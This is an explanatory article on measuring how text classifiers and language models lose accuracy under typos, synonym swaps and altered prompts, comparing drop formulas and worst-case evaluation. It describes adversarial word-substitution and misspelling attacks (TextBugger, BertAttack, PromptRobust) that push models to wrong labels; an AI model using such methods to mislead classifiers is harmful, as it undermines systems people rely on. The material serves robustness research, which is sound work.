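# Measuring the accuracy drop of text classifiers under perturbation, and its limits when a generative model answers in free text

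## Clean accuracy, perturbed text and two ways of classifying

Text classification is the task of assigning a text one label from a short list. A spam filter uses two labels, while a program that sorts news stories by topic uses several. Researchers often study sentiment analysis, where the text may be a film review. *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) notes that the labels for this task are usually positive and negative, sometimes with neutral as a third. To measure how good a classifier is, researchers run it on a test set, a collection of texts kept out of its training, each with a label that the makers of the collection take to be correct. The classifier's accuracy is the share of these texts it labels correctly. That figure applies to the texts as written, but real users misspell words and phrase the same thing in different ways. Researchers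 therefore also change the test texts, in ways that should not change the correct labels, and measure accuracy again. The difference between the two scores is the accuracy drop, the usual measure of robustness to changes in wording.

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, trained a sentiment classifier on film reviews. One test review, labelled negative, begins "This movie had terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors". The classifier rated it negative with 78.0% confidence, which counts as a correct answer when measuring clean accuracy, the share of unchanged items that the classifier gets right. Alzantot and colleagues then replaced "terrible" with "horrific" and "horrifying", and swapped two other words for near-synonyms. The changed review is just as hostile and keeps its negative label, but the classifier rated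 it positive with 59.8% confidence. This counts as an error when measuring perturbed accuracy, the share of changed items that the classifier gets right.

A change of this sort is called a perturbation. An evaluator may make several perturbed versions of each item, in which case perturbed accuracy is an average over them. If the classifier labels three of four versions of a review correctly, the review contributes 0.75. The accuracy drop is clean accuracy minus perturbed accuracy, in percentage points, though some studies divide this difference by clean accuracy.

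### Changing the item or the instruction

Perturbations differ in how much of the text they change. The table shows one example of each common kind, applied to a shortened version of the review. The right-hand column shows the same kinds of change applied to an instruction, which a language model needs in order to classify text.

| Kind | Change to the review | Change to the instruction |
|---|---|---|
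| None | This movie had terrible acting. | Classify this review as positive or negative. |
| Character | This movie had terirble acting. | Clasify this review as positive or negative. |
| Word | This movie had horrific acting. | Label this review as positive or negative. |
| Sentence | This movie had terrible acting. We saw it on a Tuesday. | Classify this review as positive or negative. The review is in English. |
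| Paraphrase | The actors in this film were awful. | Is the writer's verdict on the film positive or negative? |

The two columns test different things, although they look alike. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) treats the input to a language model as a prompt, which states the task, followed by a sample, which is the text to classify. The same prompt goes in front of every sample, so a typo in the prompt can make hundreds of answers wrong, while a typo in a review can make only one wrong. If one misspelt prompt is used for all 872 film-review sentences that the study took from a test set called SST-2, the resulting score tests only one misspelling. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, also list noisy input and sensitivity to the wording of prompts as separate dimensions of robustness, although they expect the two to overlap.

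Altering the prompt as well as the text can lower accuracy further. With clean prompts, Zhu and colleagues measured an accuracy of 96.10% for GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on unchanged SST-2 items, and 63.51% on SST-2 items from AdvGLUE, a 2021 collection of texts altered to mislead language models. When they also altered the prompt using BertAttack, a word-replacement method, accuracy on the AdvGLUE items fell to 0.00%.

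Zero is a strange score on a task with two labels, since random guessing would get about half the reviews right. Either GPT-4 gave the opposite label every time, or it wrote answers that the scoring program could not match to the right label. We can't tell which from accuracy alone. Many older classifiers can only output a label, so this ambiguity hardly arises for them.

### Labels from an output layer and labels from text

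Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, define a classifier as a function from texts to one of K labels, and for the neural networks they attacked this is literally true. *BERT* (2018), the paper behind a widely used language model of that name, gives the standard construction. The network turns the text into a vector C of H numbers. For a task with K labels, the developer adds a matrix W with K rows and H columns, and the network computes

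softmax(C Wᵀ).

The product C Wᵀ is a list of K scores, one for each label, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one. The label with the highest probability is the answer. A sentiment classifier of this type will return positive or negative even if the input is a shopping list or a string of random letters, so its answer may be wrong but is never ambiguous.

A language model can also classify text by writing the label as a word. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced the T5 model, took this approach by turning every task into one of producing text. In one task, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and the possible labels are "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction". Because the model can produce any text, it could in principle write "hamburger", which is the paper's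 own example. The paper counted any output outside the list as wrong, but none of the trained models produced one.

Those models were trained on thousands of examples with exactly these label words. A model given the labels only in its instruction is less reliable at returning one of them. *Linguistic Intelligence in Large Language Models for Telecommunications* (2024) reports a test in which four models were told to return only the class label, with replies limited to three tokens (words or pieces of words). Llama-2 and Zephyr complied, but Falcon and Mistral sometimes returned strings such as "Understood. I will" or "Based on the". The limit probably caused some of these failures, since a reply that opens with "Based on the" may well have reached a correct label a few words later.

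One response is to give stricter instructions. A prompt in *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification* (2026) requires the answer to match a category name exactly, including case, spelling and singular or plural form, and to be a single token. No answer can meet both requirements if the category name has several tokens.

Free text can badly distort even the clean score, as the results of Zhu and colleagues before perturbation show. On the task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing, Flan-T5-large had an accuracy of 86.67%, while Dolly, which has more parameters, had 0.53% and Cerebras-GPT had 0.00%. A program that always gave the same answer would do far better than the last two on any reasonably mixed test set, so their scores most likely reflect missing labels rather than wrong judgements. Zhu and colleagues sensibly left both models out of their perturbation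 study, since an accuracy near zero can barely drop.

A classifier that writes its answer needs a scorer, a procedure that turns the output into a label or marks it correct or incorrect. The scorer can search for the label word, use a second language model to read the reply, or compare the probabilities that the classifier assigns to each label. Comparing probabilities always yields a label, as a fixed output layer does, but it does not test what a user would see.

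"Generative classifier" here means a language model that classifies by writing text. The term also has an older meaning, a model of the probability of the text given the class, which *Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) traces to work from 1975.

### From fixed labels to prompts

Most methods for perturbing text predate this way of classifying. The idea came from image recognition, where researchers had found that changes too small to see could make a classifier fail. Text has no such invisible changes. According to *TextBugger* (2018), one of the first attempts to apply the idea to text replaced words until the classifier erred, which changed the meaning considerably.

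The methods of 2018 tried to avoid this. Gao and colleagues ranked a text's words by how much each affected the classifier's output, then misspelt the most important ones by swapping, replacing, deleting or inserting a letter, so that "heart" became "herat". Alzantot and colleagues kept the spelling and searched for synonyms. Their program picked a word, listed its nearest neighbours in a table of word meanings, discarded those that did not fit the surrounding text and kept the one that moved the classifier furthest towards the wrong label. It then combined the most promising versions of the review, repeating the process for up to 20 rounds. The program caused errors on 97% of 1,000 reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly, changing 14.7% of the words on average. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) sorted the work of these years into attacks by misspelling,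 synonym and paraphrase.

Both searches use the classifier's numerical scores for the labels to choose changes to the text, and a fixed output layer supplies those scores at every step. In 2023 Zhu and colleagues adapted seven existing methods, including that of Gao and colleagues, to the prompts of language models. They produced 4,788 altered prompts over 13 datasets, only some of which are classification tasks. Averaged over datasets and models, the loss relative to the clean score ranged from 11% for appending a phrase such as "and true is true" to 33% for BertAttack. The loss varied more between models, from 8% for GPT-4 and Flan-UL2 to 69% for Vicuna. These models date from 2023, so the numbers are no guide to how current systems would score. The design, which compares a clean score with a perturbed score by ratio or difference for a set of perturbations, has dated less.

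### Where a measured drop can come from

Suppose that a language model labels 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly, but only 780 after someone adds typos. Its accuracy has dropped by 12 percentage points. This drop can come from the model, invalid perturbations, the scorer, chance or any combination of these.

The measure is meant to capture the part of the accuracy drop that comes from the model. Gao and colleagues explained this failure in some detail for the older word-based classifiers. Such a classifier looks up each word in a dictionary of limited size and gives every unlisted word the same entry, "unknown", so it no longer recognises a misspelt "heart". If a typo hides the most telling word of a review in this way and the classifier changes its answer, the typo has exposed a real weakness in the model.

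An invalid perturbation changes the right answer or leaves it undecidable. If "terrible" is changed to "terrific" and the review becomes positive, a classifier that answers positive is correct, but it is scored as wrong because the test set keeps the original label. Perturbing an instruction can also make it invalid. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, one altered prompt replaced "choose" with "pause", so that it asked the model to "pause between 'positive' and 'negative'", and the human evaluators rejected it. In the study by Alzantot and colleagues, 92.3% of the volunteers' answers on perturbed reviews agreed with the original label. Some of the other 7.7% may be ordinary mistakes that the volunteers would also have made on unchanged reviews.

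A perturbation can change the form of a generative model's answer as well as its judgement. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, one model responded to a prompt with typos by writing "None of the above choices", which they reasonably took as a failure to understand the input. But a model may also answer "negative" for a clean review and "The reviewer hated it" for the misspelt version. A scorer that looks for the word "negative" will then record an error even though the judgement is the same, which cannot happen with a classifier that has a fixed output layer.

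Measured accuracy can vary by chance even when the texts are unchanged. Language models often pick their words partly at random, so the same review can get different labels on two runs, and a test set is only a sample of the reviews it could have contained. The technical settings used to run a model can also change its labels. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 classifiers and tested each on fixed texts, changing only these settings. One setting was padding, the filler that brings all texts in a batch to the same length. Changing the padding alone altered about 10% of the predicted labels. All of these changes occurred in classifiers built on GPT-2, an older language model, where the filler shifts the position numbers of the real words. Padding altered no labels in classifiers built on BERT or on two newer pretrained models.

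Identical settings gave identical results every time, so this is not strictly random, but it can affect a measured accuracy drop in the same way as randomness. If the software pads each batch to the length of its longest text, adding a sentence to one review can change the padding of all the others, and a susceptible model may then label some of them differently.

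## Formulas for the accuracy drop and where they disagree

The accuracies before and after a perturbation do not show which answers changed. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 film reviews, then labels them again after someone adds typos to each one. Each review falls into one of four groups, depending on whether its first label was correct and whether its second was.

| | Right with typos | Wrong with typos | Total |
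|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the clean text | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Wrong on the clean text | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

There are at least five ways to express the drop from 90% clean accuracy to 84% perturbed accuracy. In the formulas below, a is the number of reviews that were right both times (810), b is the number that went from right to wrong (90), and c is the number that went from wrong to right (30). C and P are clean and perturbed accuracy, and g is the accuracy of guessing, which is 50% if the two labels are equally common.

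| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | C − P | 6 percentage points |
| Performance drop rate (PDR) | 1 − P/C | 6.7% |
| Attack success rate | b/(a + b) | 10% |
| Chance-adjusted drop | (C − P)/(C − g) | 15% |
| Cohen's h | 2 arcsin √P − 2 arcsin √C | −0.18 |

In absolute terms, the classifier gets six fewer reviews right in every hundred. The PDR is the same loss as a share of clean accuracy, here one in fifteen. The attack success rate is the share of initially correct answers that became wrong. Alzantot and colleagues reported a rate of 97% for their synonym search. If each item has several perturbed versions, a single error among them counts as a success, so the rate then depends on worst-case accuracy.

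### Net losses and lost answers

The PDR and the attack success rate have the same denominator, so they can differ only in the numerator. Writing both in terms of the four groups gives

PDR = 1 − (a + c)/(a + b) = (b − c)/(a + b)

attack success rate = b/(a + b).

The attack success rate exceeds the PDR by c/(a + b), here 30/900 or 3.3 percentage points. The two are equal only if c is zero, meaning that no item improves. A search that alters only texts the classifier labelled correctly makes c zero by design. With ordinary typos, some wrong answers usually become right, so the PDR is lower. Unlike the attack success rate, the PDR can also be negative.

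The two accuracies are enough to calculate the PDR but not the attack success rate. If accuracy on 1,000 reviews falls from 90% to 84%, anywhere from 60 to 160 reviews may have gone from right to wrong, so the attack success rate could be between 6.7% and 17.8%. Calculating it exactly requires the results for each review.

The survey by Chang and colleagues prints a formula for the attack success rate that breaks down on this table:

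Σ ( I[f(A(x)) ≠ y] / I[f(x) = y] ).

Here f(x) is the classifier's label for text x, A(x) is the perturbed text, y is the right label, and I[...] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Because the fraction stands inside the sum, each of the 100 reviews that were wrong from the start adds a division by zero. The obvious repair is to sum the top and bottom separately, as the survey does in its formula for the PDR. That gives 160/900, or 17.8%, which is still wrong, because the numerator now includes the 70 reviews that were wrong both times. A correct numerator counts only the items that meet both conditions:

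Σ I[f(x) = y] · I[f(A(x)) ≠ y] / Σ I[f(x) = y] = 90/900.

### Allowing for guesses

If typos destroyed all the information in the reviews, a classifier could still get about half of them right by guessing. Accuracy would fall from 90% to 50%, a PDR of only 44%, even though the classifier could do no better than guess. The same drop to guessing would give a PDR of 63% with three equally common labels and 72% with four. This makes PDRs hard to compare across tasks with different numbers of labels.

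The chance-adjusted drop divides the lost accuracy by the difference between clean accuracy and chance accuracy, so a classifier that falls to chance accuracy always has a drop of 100%. In the example, the classifier started 40 points above chance and lost 6 of them, a drop of 15%. As the number of labels grows, chance accuracy g approaches zero and the chance-adjusted drop approaches the PDR.

The result depends heavily on g. If 80% of the reviews were positive, a program that always answered "positive" would score 80%, so g would be 80% and the same fall from 90% to 84% would remove 60% of the accuracy above g. The measure also requires a clean accuracy well above g, which a model that answers in free text may not reach.

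### How PromptRobust used the PDR

Zhu and colleagues introduced the PDR for language models because their 13 datasets did not share a scoring scale. They scored classification by accuracy, reading comprehension by F1 (overlap with the reference answer) and translation by BLEU (overlap of word sequences with a reference translation). A five-point loss means something different on each scale, so they divided each perturbed score by the clean score for the same model, dataset and prompt.

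For each dataset, the researchers wrote ten prompts that state the task and ten that give the model a role, such as sentiment classifier. Adding three worked examples to each produced another twenty. They kept the three best-scoring prompts of each of the four types and applied seven attacks to them, producing 84 altered prompts for each model and dataset. TextBugger and DeepWordBug (the method of Gao and colleagues) misspell words, while TextFooler and BertAttack replace them. CheckList appends a random string of letters and digits, and StressTest appends an irrelevant phrase. For the seventh attack, Semantic, the researchers had prompts written in six other languages and translated them back into English.

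They ran the attacks on five models. With 13 datasets, this would give 5,460 altered prompts, but Vicuna and Llama 2 produced meaningless output on four datasets, which removes 672 and leaves 4,788. The paper's footnote subtracts 336 × 3 × 2, which would leave 3,444, but subtracting 336 × 2 gives the total of 4,788.

The table shows the average PDR in percent for each attack and model. A negative value means that the score rose.

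| Attack | Flan-T5-large | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Flan-UL2 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Printed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 9 | 81 | 67 | 4 | 14 | 3 | 21 |
| DeepWordBug | 13 | 69 | 41 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 17 |
| TextFooler | 20 | 80 | 68 | 14 | 32 | 18 | 31 |
| BertAttack | 21 | 84 | 74 | 16 | 34 | 27 | 33 |
| CheckList | 4 | 64 | 34 | 4 | 7 | −2 | 12 |
| StressTest | 18 | 29 | 20 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 11 |
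| Semantic | 10 | 74 | 66 | 6 | 26 | 3 | 22 |
| All attacks | 13 | 69 | 51 | 8 | 18 | 8 | |

Word-replacement attacks did the most damage in every model. The paper's introduction gives their average loss as 39%, but its results section and table give 33%. Prompts with worked examples lost 21% on average, compared with 33% or 34% for prompts without them. Losses varied widely between prompts. For BertAttack, the mean was 33% and the standard deviation was 34 points, so losses ranged from almost nothing to nearly everything.

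GPT-4's column is not comparable with the others because Zhu and colleagues tested it on prompts they had found for ChatGPT. Searching for a damaging prompt took about 100 passes through a dataset on average, which was too expensive with GPT-4. Prompts generally do less harm to models they weren't made for. Flan-T5-large lost 21% to BertAttack prompts made for it but only 5% to those made for ChatGPT. GPT-4's average drop of 8% may therefore be due as much to the use of ChatGPT's prompts as to the model itself, a possibility Zhu and colleagues acknowledge.

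Later studies changed both the models and the attacks. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, tested Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5-large on three of the same classification tasks. They barred the search from changing label words or common function words. The average PDR was 17.4% under TextFooler and 7.7% under DeepWordBug, roughly half the 2023 averages. Llama 3, the newer model, was more fragile, with an average PDR of 19.2% compared with 5.9% for Flan-T5-large. Since the models, the tasks and the search all differ from those of 2023, the lower figures don't show that language models in general had become more robust.

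Agrawal and colleagues also had a model correct the altered instruction before using it. The best version, which they trained for this and applied repeatedly, lowered the losses to 7.2% and 3.0%. They report an average improvement of 59.2%, which is the relative reduction in the loss. The average loss fell from about 12.5% to about 5% of clean accuracy.

In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023) tested successive versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen on altered prompts from the 2023 collection, and they have since extended the study to GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen 3. They found no steady improvement from one version to the next. With the altered prompts, three successive releases of GPT-4o achieved accuracies of 88.9%, 88.1% and 83.0% at judging whether a sentence answers a question.

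### Low clean scores and reversed rankings

In one case from the same study, the choice of formula reverses the result. The table shows accuracy on SST-2, the film-review test set, for three releases of GPT-3.5, with a clean instruction and with an altered one. The last three columns are calculated from the two accuracies.

| Release | Clean | Altered instruction | Absolute drop | PDR | Cohen's h |
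|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0613 | 87.4% | 55.6% | 31.8 points | 36% | −0.73 |
| 1106 | 18.9% | 3.8% | 15.1 points | 80% | −0.51 |
| 0125 | 74.2% | 43.0% | 31.2 points | 42% | −0.65 |

Release 1106 is the most robust of the three by absolute drop but the least robust by PDR. It lost fewer points because its clean accuracy was already low. The chance-adjusted drop is misleading here because a clean accuracy below 50% makes the denominator negative, so the loss appears as a 49% gain. Liu and colleagues looked at the outputs and found that this release often ignored the requested answer format. Its low clean accuracy is the main finding, and none of the drop measures can substitute for reporting it.

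Such reversals also occur when both models are reasonably accurate. In *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024) tested how well models identify the intent of requests to a voice assistant, such as setting an alarm for "wake me up at five am this week". They replaced up to three words per request with synonyms. The accuracy of JointBERT, a classifier with a fixed set of labels, fell from 90.43% to 78.29%, while that of GPT-3.5, prompted with a few examples, fell from 65.54% to 54.59%. JointBERT lost more points (12.1 against 11.0), but GPT-3.5 lost a larger share of its accuracy (16.7% against 13.4%). Cohen's h, like the absolute drop, shows a larger decline for JointBERT (−0.34) than for GPT-3.5 (−0.22).

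Both rankings are correct. The absolute drop is more useful for estimating how many more requests JointBERT will fail on once users vary their wording. The PDR is more useful for estimating what proportion of a model's successes depends on the exact wording. For choosing between the two models, perturbed accuracy matters more than either measure, and JointBERT's is almost 24 points higher.

Qiang and colleagues report a second, clearer example. They replaced words with others that sound alike, turning "give me more lite" into "give mi moore lite". GPT-3.5, prompted without examples, lost only 1% of its accuracy, going from 61.39% to 60.69%. A version of LLaMA-7b trained on the task lost 17% but was still right on 74.31% of the altered requests. GPT-3.5 therefore had the lower PDR but made more errors on both the clean and the altered text. Liu and colleagues likewise conclude that the PDR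 cannot be the only measure, because a small value may reflect low scores both before and after the text is altered.

Reporting both accuracies also lets readers check the ratio. Qiang and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 82.78%, a perturbed accuracy of 80.21% and a PDR of 8.62% for LLaMA-7b in their paraphrase results, but those accuracies give a PDR of 3.1%. A clean accuracy of 87.78% would give 8.62%, so the most likely explanation is one wrong digit in the clean accuracy.

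### Averages of ratios

A study with several datasets has to combine its results, and with ratios the order of the steps matters. One can compute a PDR for each dataset and average those, or average the accuracies first and compute a single PDR. The second method gives

1 − ΣP/ΣC = Σ(C × PDR)/ΣC,

which is also an average of the separate PDRs, but one in which each dataset counts in proportion to its clean accuracy. The two methods agree if the PDR is the same everywhere or if all clean accuracies are equal, and otherwise only by coincidence.

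If accuracy falls from 90% to 72% on one dataset and rises from 10% to 16% on another, the PDRs are 20% and −60%. Their average is −20%, which looks like an improvement, but average accuracy has fallen from 50% to 44%, a relative drop of 12%.

The formulas rarely disagree as much on real results when clean scores are similar. Zhu and colleagues report GPT-4's accuracy on five tasks, first with clean texts and then with the altered texts of AdvGLUE. The five PDRs average 16.6%, while the PDR calculated from the average accuracies, 81.48% and 66.91%, is 17.9%.

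When clean scores are low, a few gains can dominate the average PDR. The same researchers tried BertAttack prompts made for Flan-T5-large on Vicuna and found an average PDR of −139%, with a standard deviation of 567 points. A PDR of −139% corresponds to a score more than doubling, but many of Vicuna's clean scores were very low. A rise from 5% to 50% on one dataset gives a PDR of −900%, enough to cancel out nine datasets on which accuracy fell to zero. The average is therefore a poor guide to how Vicuna usually responded to these prompts.

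The average drop also depends on how results are grouped when some models are tested on fewer datasets. For BertAttack, *PromptRobust* reports an overall average of 33%, but the 13 dataset averages have a mean of 35% and the six model averages a mean of 43%. Vicuna and Llama 2, the two most fragile models, have results for only nine datasets, so they weigh more in some of these averages than in others. Agrawal and colleagues avoided this problem by testing every combination of model, dataset and attack. Their averages come to about 12.5% whether grouped by attack, model or dataset.

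### Cohen's h as a replacement

In *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024) mainly criticize the PDR for weighing gains and losses differently. In their example, a fall in score from 0.8 to 0.1 gives a PDR of 0.875, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 gives −7, so the gain counts eight times as much as a loss of the same size. This hardly matters when an attacker looks only for changes that lower the score. It matters more for the ordinary variation they studied, such as typos, capital letters and paraphrases, because some of those changes raise the score.

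They also object that the PDR is undefined when the clean score is zero. They calculate it separately for each question, comparing the score on the original wording, which is either 0 or 1, with the average score over its variants. If the model gets the original wording wrong but some variants right, the question has no PDR and is left out of the average. In the 1,000-review table, this removes the 30 reviews that improved. Reviews that were wrong both times get a PDR of zero by their convention, so the average becomes 90/970, or 9.3%, instead of 6.7%. Leaving out those 70 reviews as well gives 90/900, which is the attack success rate.

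Ackerman and colleagues list the 2023 study among those affected, but its formula sums the scores over the whole dataset before dividing, so one wrong answer cannot make the ratio undefined. That would happen only if the clean score for the whole dataset were zero.

They propose Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between two proportions that the statistician Jacob Cohen described in a 1988 book on behavioural research. Each accuracy p is first transformed into

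ψ(p) = 2 arcsin √p,

with the angle in radians, and h is ψ(P) − ψ(C). It runs from −π to π, with negative values for losses. The fall from 0.8 to 0.1 gives −1.57, and the rise from 0.1 to 0.8 gives +1.57. Nothing is undefined, because ψ exists for every accuracy from 0 to 1.

The transformation stretches the scale near 0 and 1. Its slope is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so for small changes

h ≈ (P − C)/√(p(1 − p)),

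where p lies between the two accuracies. The denominator is the standard deviation of a single answer that is right with probability p. Near 87%, the middle of the worked example, it is 0.336, and a drop of 6 points gives an h of about −0.18. Near 50% the same drop gives only −0.12. The reasoning is that accuracy fluctuates less from sample to sample when it is close to 0 or 100%, so a given change there is easier to detect.

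A fall from 100% to 80% gives an h of −0.93, and accuracy would have to fall from 80% to 36% to give the same value. That equivalence holds for two independent samples, but a robustness test gives the model the same items twice. The strength of the evidence for a drop then depends on how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right, which h does not take into account.

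Ackerman and colleagues compute h for each item and divide it by π, so that it runs from −1 to 1. With one variant per item, each item contributes −1 if it went from right to wrong, +1 if it went from wrong to right and 0 otherwise. The average over the 1,000 reviews is then (30 − 90)/1,000, or −0.06, which is the absolute drop with a minus sign. With several variants per item, the curve in h affects the result again. An item that was right at first and is right in three of four variants contributes −0.33, where a plain difference would give −0.25.

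For items that the model first got right, h and the PDR correlate at about 0.995, so switching measures matters mostly for items that started out wrong. The absolute drop is symmetric and defined everywhere, so it handles those items too, and it needs no arcsine. Compared with the absolute drop, h adds a scale that accounts for how variable accuracy is at different levels, and conventional labels for its size: very small below 0.2, small from 0.2, medium from 0.5 and large from 0.8.

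Those labels are a doubtful guide to practical importance. The worked example's h of −0.18 counts as very small, yet errors rose by 60%, from 100 to 160. Whether that matters depends on how much harm an error does, which differs between sorting film reviews and screening medical messages. An h of −0.18 also can't be converted into a share of correct answers lost without the clean accuracy, whereas a PDR of 6.7% means that one correct answer in fifteen was lost.

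## Averaging over perturbations or taking the worst one

The formulas for the accuracy drop compare clean accuracy with accuracy on altered reviews. If each review has several altered versions, an evaluator can calculate the second accuracy in two ways. Suppose each of 1,000 reviews has four altered versions, and a classifier gets all four right for 900 reviews and three right for the other 100. Its accuracy averaged over all versions is 97.5%. If a review counts as correct only when the classifier gets every version right, its accuracy is 90%.

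The versions that an evaluator allows for a text x form the text's perturbation set, B(x). Let r(x′) be 1 if the classifier labels version x′ correctly and 0 if it does not. For N texts, the two scores are

average-case accuracy = (1/N) Σ [mean of r(x′) over B(x)]

robust accuracy = (1/N) Σ [minimum of r(x′) over B(x)].

Average-case accuracy estimates how often users will get a right answer if their wordings resemble those in the set. Robust accuracy suits a spam filter, since a spammer can keep rewording a message until it gets through. Robust accuracy can't exceed average-case accuracy, and adding versions to the set can lower it but not raise it.

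A perturbed instruction complicates this because it applies to every text. Zhu and colleagues searched for the altered prompt that lowered accuracy most across a whole dataset, whereas robust accuracy uses the worst prompt for each text separately. If three altered prompts each cause errors on a different tenth of the reviews, accuracy with the worst prompt is 90%, but robust accuracy is 70%.

### Upper bounds from searches, lower bounds from certificates

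If each review has only four versions, an evaluator can test them all. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) allowed up to eight replacements for every word in a film review, using rules adapted from the synonym search by Alzantot and colleagues. The median review then has 10³¹ permitted versions, too many to test individually.

A search can test only a tiny fraction of these. If it finds a version that the classifier gets wrong, the classifier is not robust on that review, but if it finds none, an untested version may still cause an error. Accuracy after a search is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy.

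A certificate gives a lower bound because it proves that no permitted version of a review can change the label. Jia and colleagues used interval bound propagation, a method from computer vision. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers. For each number, the method records the lowest and highest values among the word's permitted replacements. It then calculates, layer by layer, the range of each later number. To find the highest value of a weighted sum, for example, it uses the top of the range where a weight is positive and the bottom where it is negative.

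If the final range lies entirely on the side of the correct label, the review is certified. If it includes both labels, the result is inconclusive, because the ranges also cover combinations of numbers that no actual choice of words produces.

The table shows the two bounds for a convolutional network, a fairly shallow type of neural network, on 1,000 film reviews. Each row gives the results for a different way of training the network.

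| Training | Lower bound (certificate) | Upper bound (search) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| With randomly altered reviews added | 0.3% | 35.2% |
| To keep the certified ranges narrow | 74.2% | 75.0% |

For the last network, robust accuracy is known to within a percentage point. For the one trained with altered reviews, it could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%, so the search result alone may be much too favourable. The last network was more robust but had lower clean accuracy than the standard one, 81% compared with 89%. Certificates for all 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds to compute, while the search took over three hours. The certificates cover only the permitted word substitutions, not typos or paraphrases.

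Interval bounds do not work well for deeper networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the ranges grow exponentially with depth and become too wide to use on BERT. It proposes a different method, which certified 76.45% of film reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews. Jia and colleagues left open whether interval bounds could be useful for models that generate text. All the worst-case results for generative models below come from testing a limited number of versions, so they are at best upper bounds on worst-case accuracy.

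### How the search affects the bound

A weak search can make a fragile classifier look robust. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proved that finding the most damaging set of replacements is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Many attacks use a greedy search, which repeatedly makes the single most damaging replacement.

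Lei and colleagues showed that greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible score for the wrong label if replacements have diminishing returns. They proved that this condition holds for two simplified types of network. Even then, greedy search may still miss an error. If the worst version would give the wrong label a probability of 70%, greedy search is guaranteed to reach only 44%, which is too low to change the answer when there are two labels.

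In *TCAB*, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) ran twelve attack methods on classifiers built on BERT and two similar models, with at most 500 queries per text. On film reviews from the IMDB test set, one method never succeeded, and the success rates of the other eleven ranged from 11% to 88%. Average clean accuracy was about 89%, so the upper bound on robust accuracy would be 79% with the weakest of these eleven attacks and 11% with the strongest.

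Part of this difference arises because some methods replace words and others replace characters. The implementation also matters, since TextBugger succeeded on 57% of the reviews when run in one software package and on 79% in another. Some of these successes are also invalid perturbations, since human raters found that only 67.6% of a sample of perturbed texts from all six datasets kept their original label.

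### More queries, more errors

Robust accuracy also depends on the number of versions tested, even if the perturbations have no effect on the classifier's error rate. Suppose a classifier has an independent 2% chance of error on each query. The chance that it gets all m versions of a text right is 0.98ᵐ, which is 90% for 5 versions, 36% for 50 and 0.004% for 500, while its average accuracy stays at 98%.

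Independence is one extreme. At the other, the classifier would always fail on the same 2% of texts and never on the rest, so robust accuracy would be 98% however many versions the evaluator tried. Repeated runs of unchanged tasks show that real models fall somewhere in between. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) gives the chance of succeeding in all of k independent runs of a task as pᵏ, where p is the chance of success in one run. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) gives the same formula but warns that actual runs are often not independent. p also differs from task to task, so even with independent runs the formula can't be applied to a model's average score.

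*FinancialAuditBench* (2026) shows how large the error would be. In eight runs of the same auditing tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 had an average success rate of 69% and succeeded every time on 44% of tasks. If the runs were independent, the second figure would be only about 5% (0.69 to the eighth power). GPT-6 Astra averaged 44% and succeeded every time on 13% of tasks, compared with 0.1% under the same formula. Failures are clearly concentrated in the harder tasks, but requiring success in all eight runs still lowered both models' scores by at least 25 points without any change to the input.

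A model's answers can still vary between runs under settings meant to remove randomness. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, asked five models the same multiple-choice questions ten times at temperature zero, where a model should always choose its most probable next token. On college mathematics, GPT-4o had a median accuracy of 69% per run but got only 44% of the questions right in all ten runs. On a set of logic puzzles, it got 99.6% right in all ten runs. The models are now old, but the results show that this variation can be large on one task and negligible on another.

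If an evaluator had given GPT-4o ten paraphrases of each mathematics question and measured a robust accuracy of 44%, the 25-point drop would not have been evidence of sensitivity to wording. Measuring worst-case accuracy for a generative model therefore requires a repeated-query control, in which the evaluator submits the unchanged text as many times as there are perturbed versions. Only the difference between robust accuracy and the share of items that the model gets right in every repeat can be attributed to the perturbations.

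The number of repeats need not match exactly, as long as there are at least as many repeats as versions. *Bank-World* (2026) runs each task eight times and, if c runs succeed, estimates the chance that k runs would all succeed as

C(c, k)/C(8, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If a model gets a review right in six of eight repeats, the control value for four perturbed versions is 15/70, or 21%. The estimate assumes that runs of the same task are independent and use the same settings.

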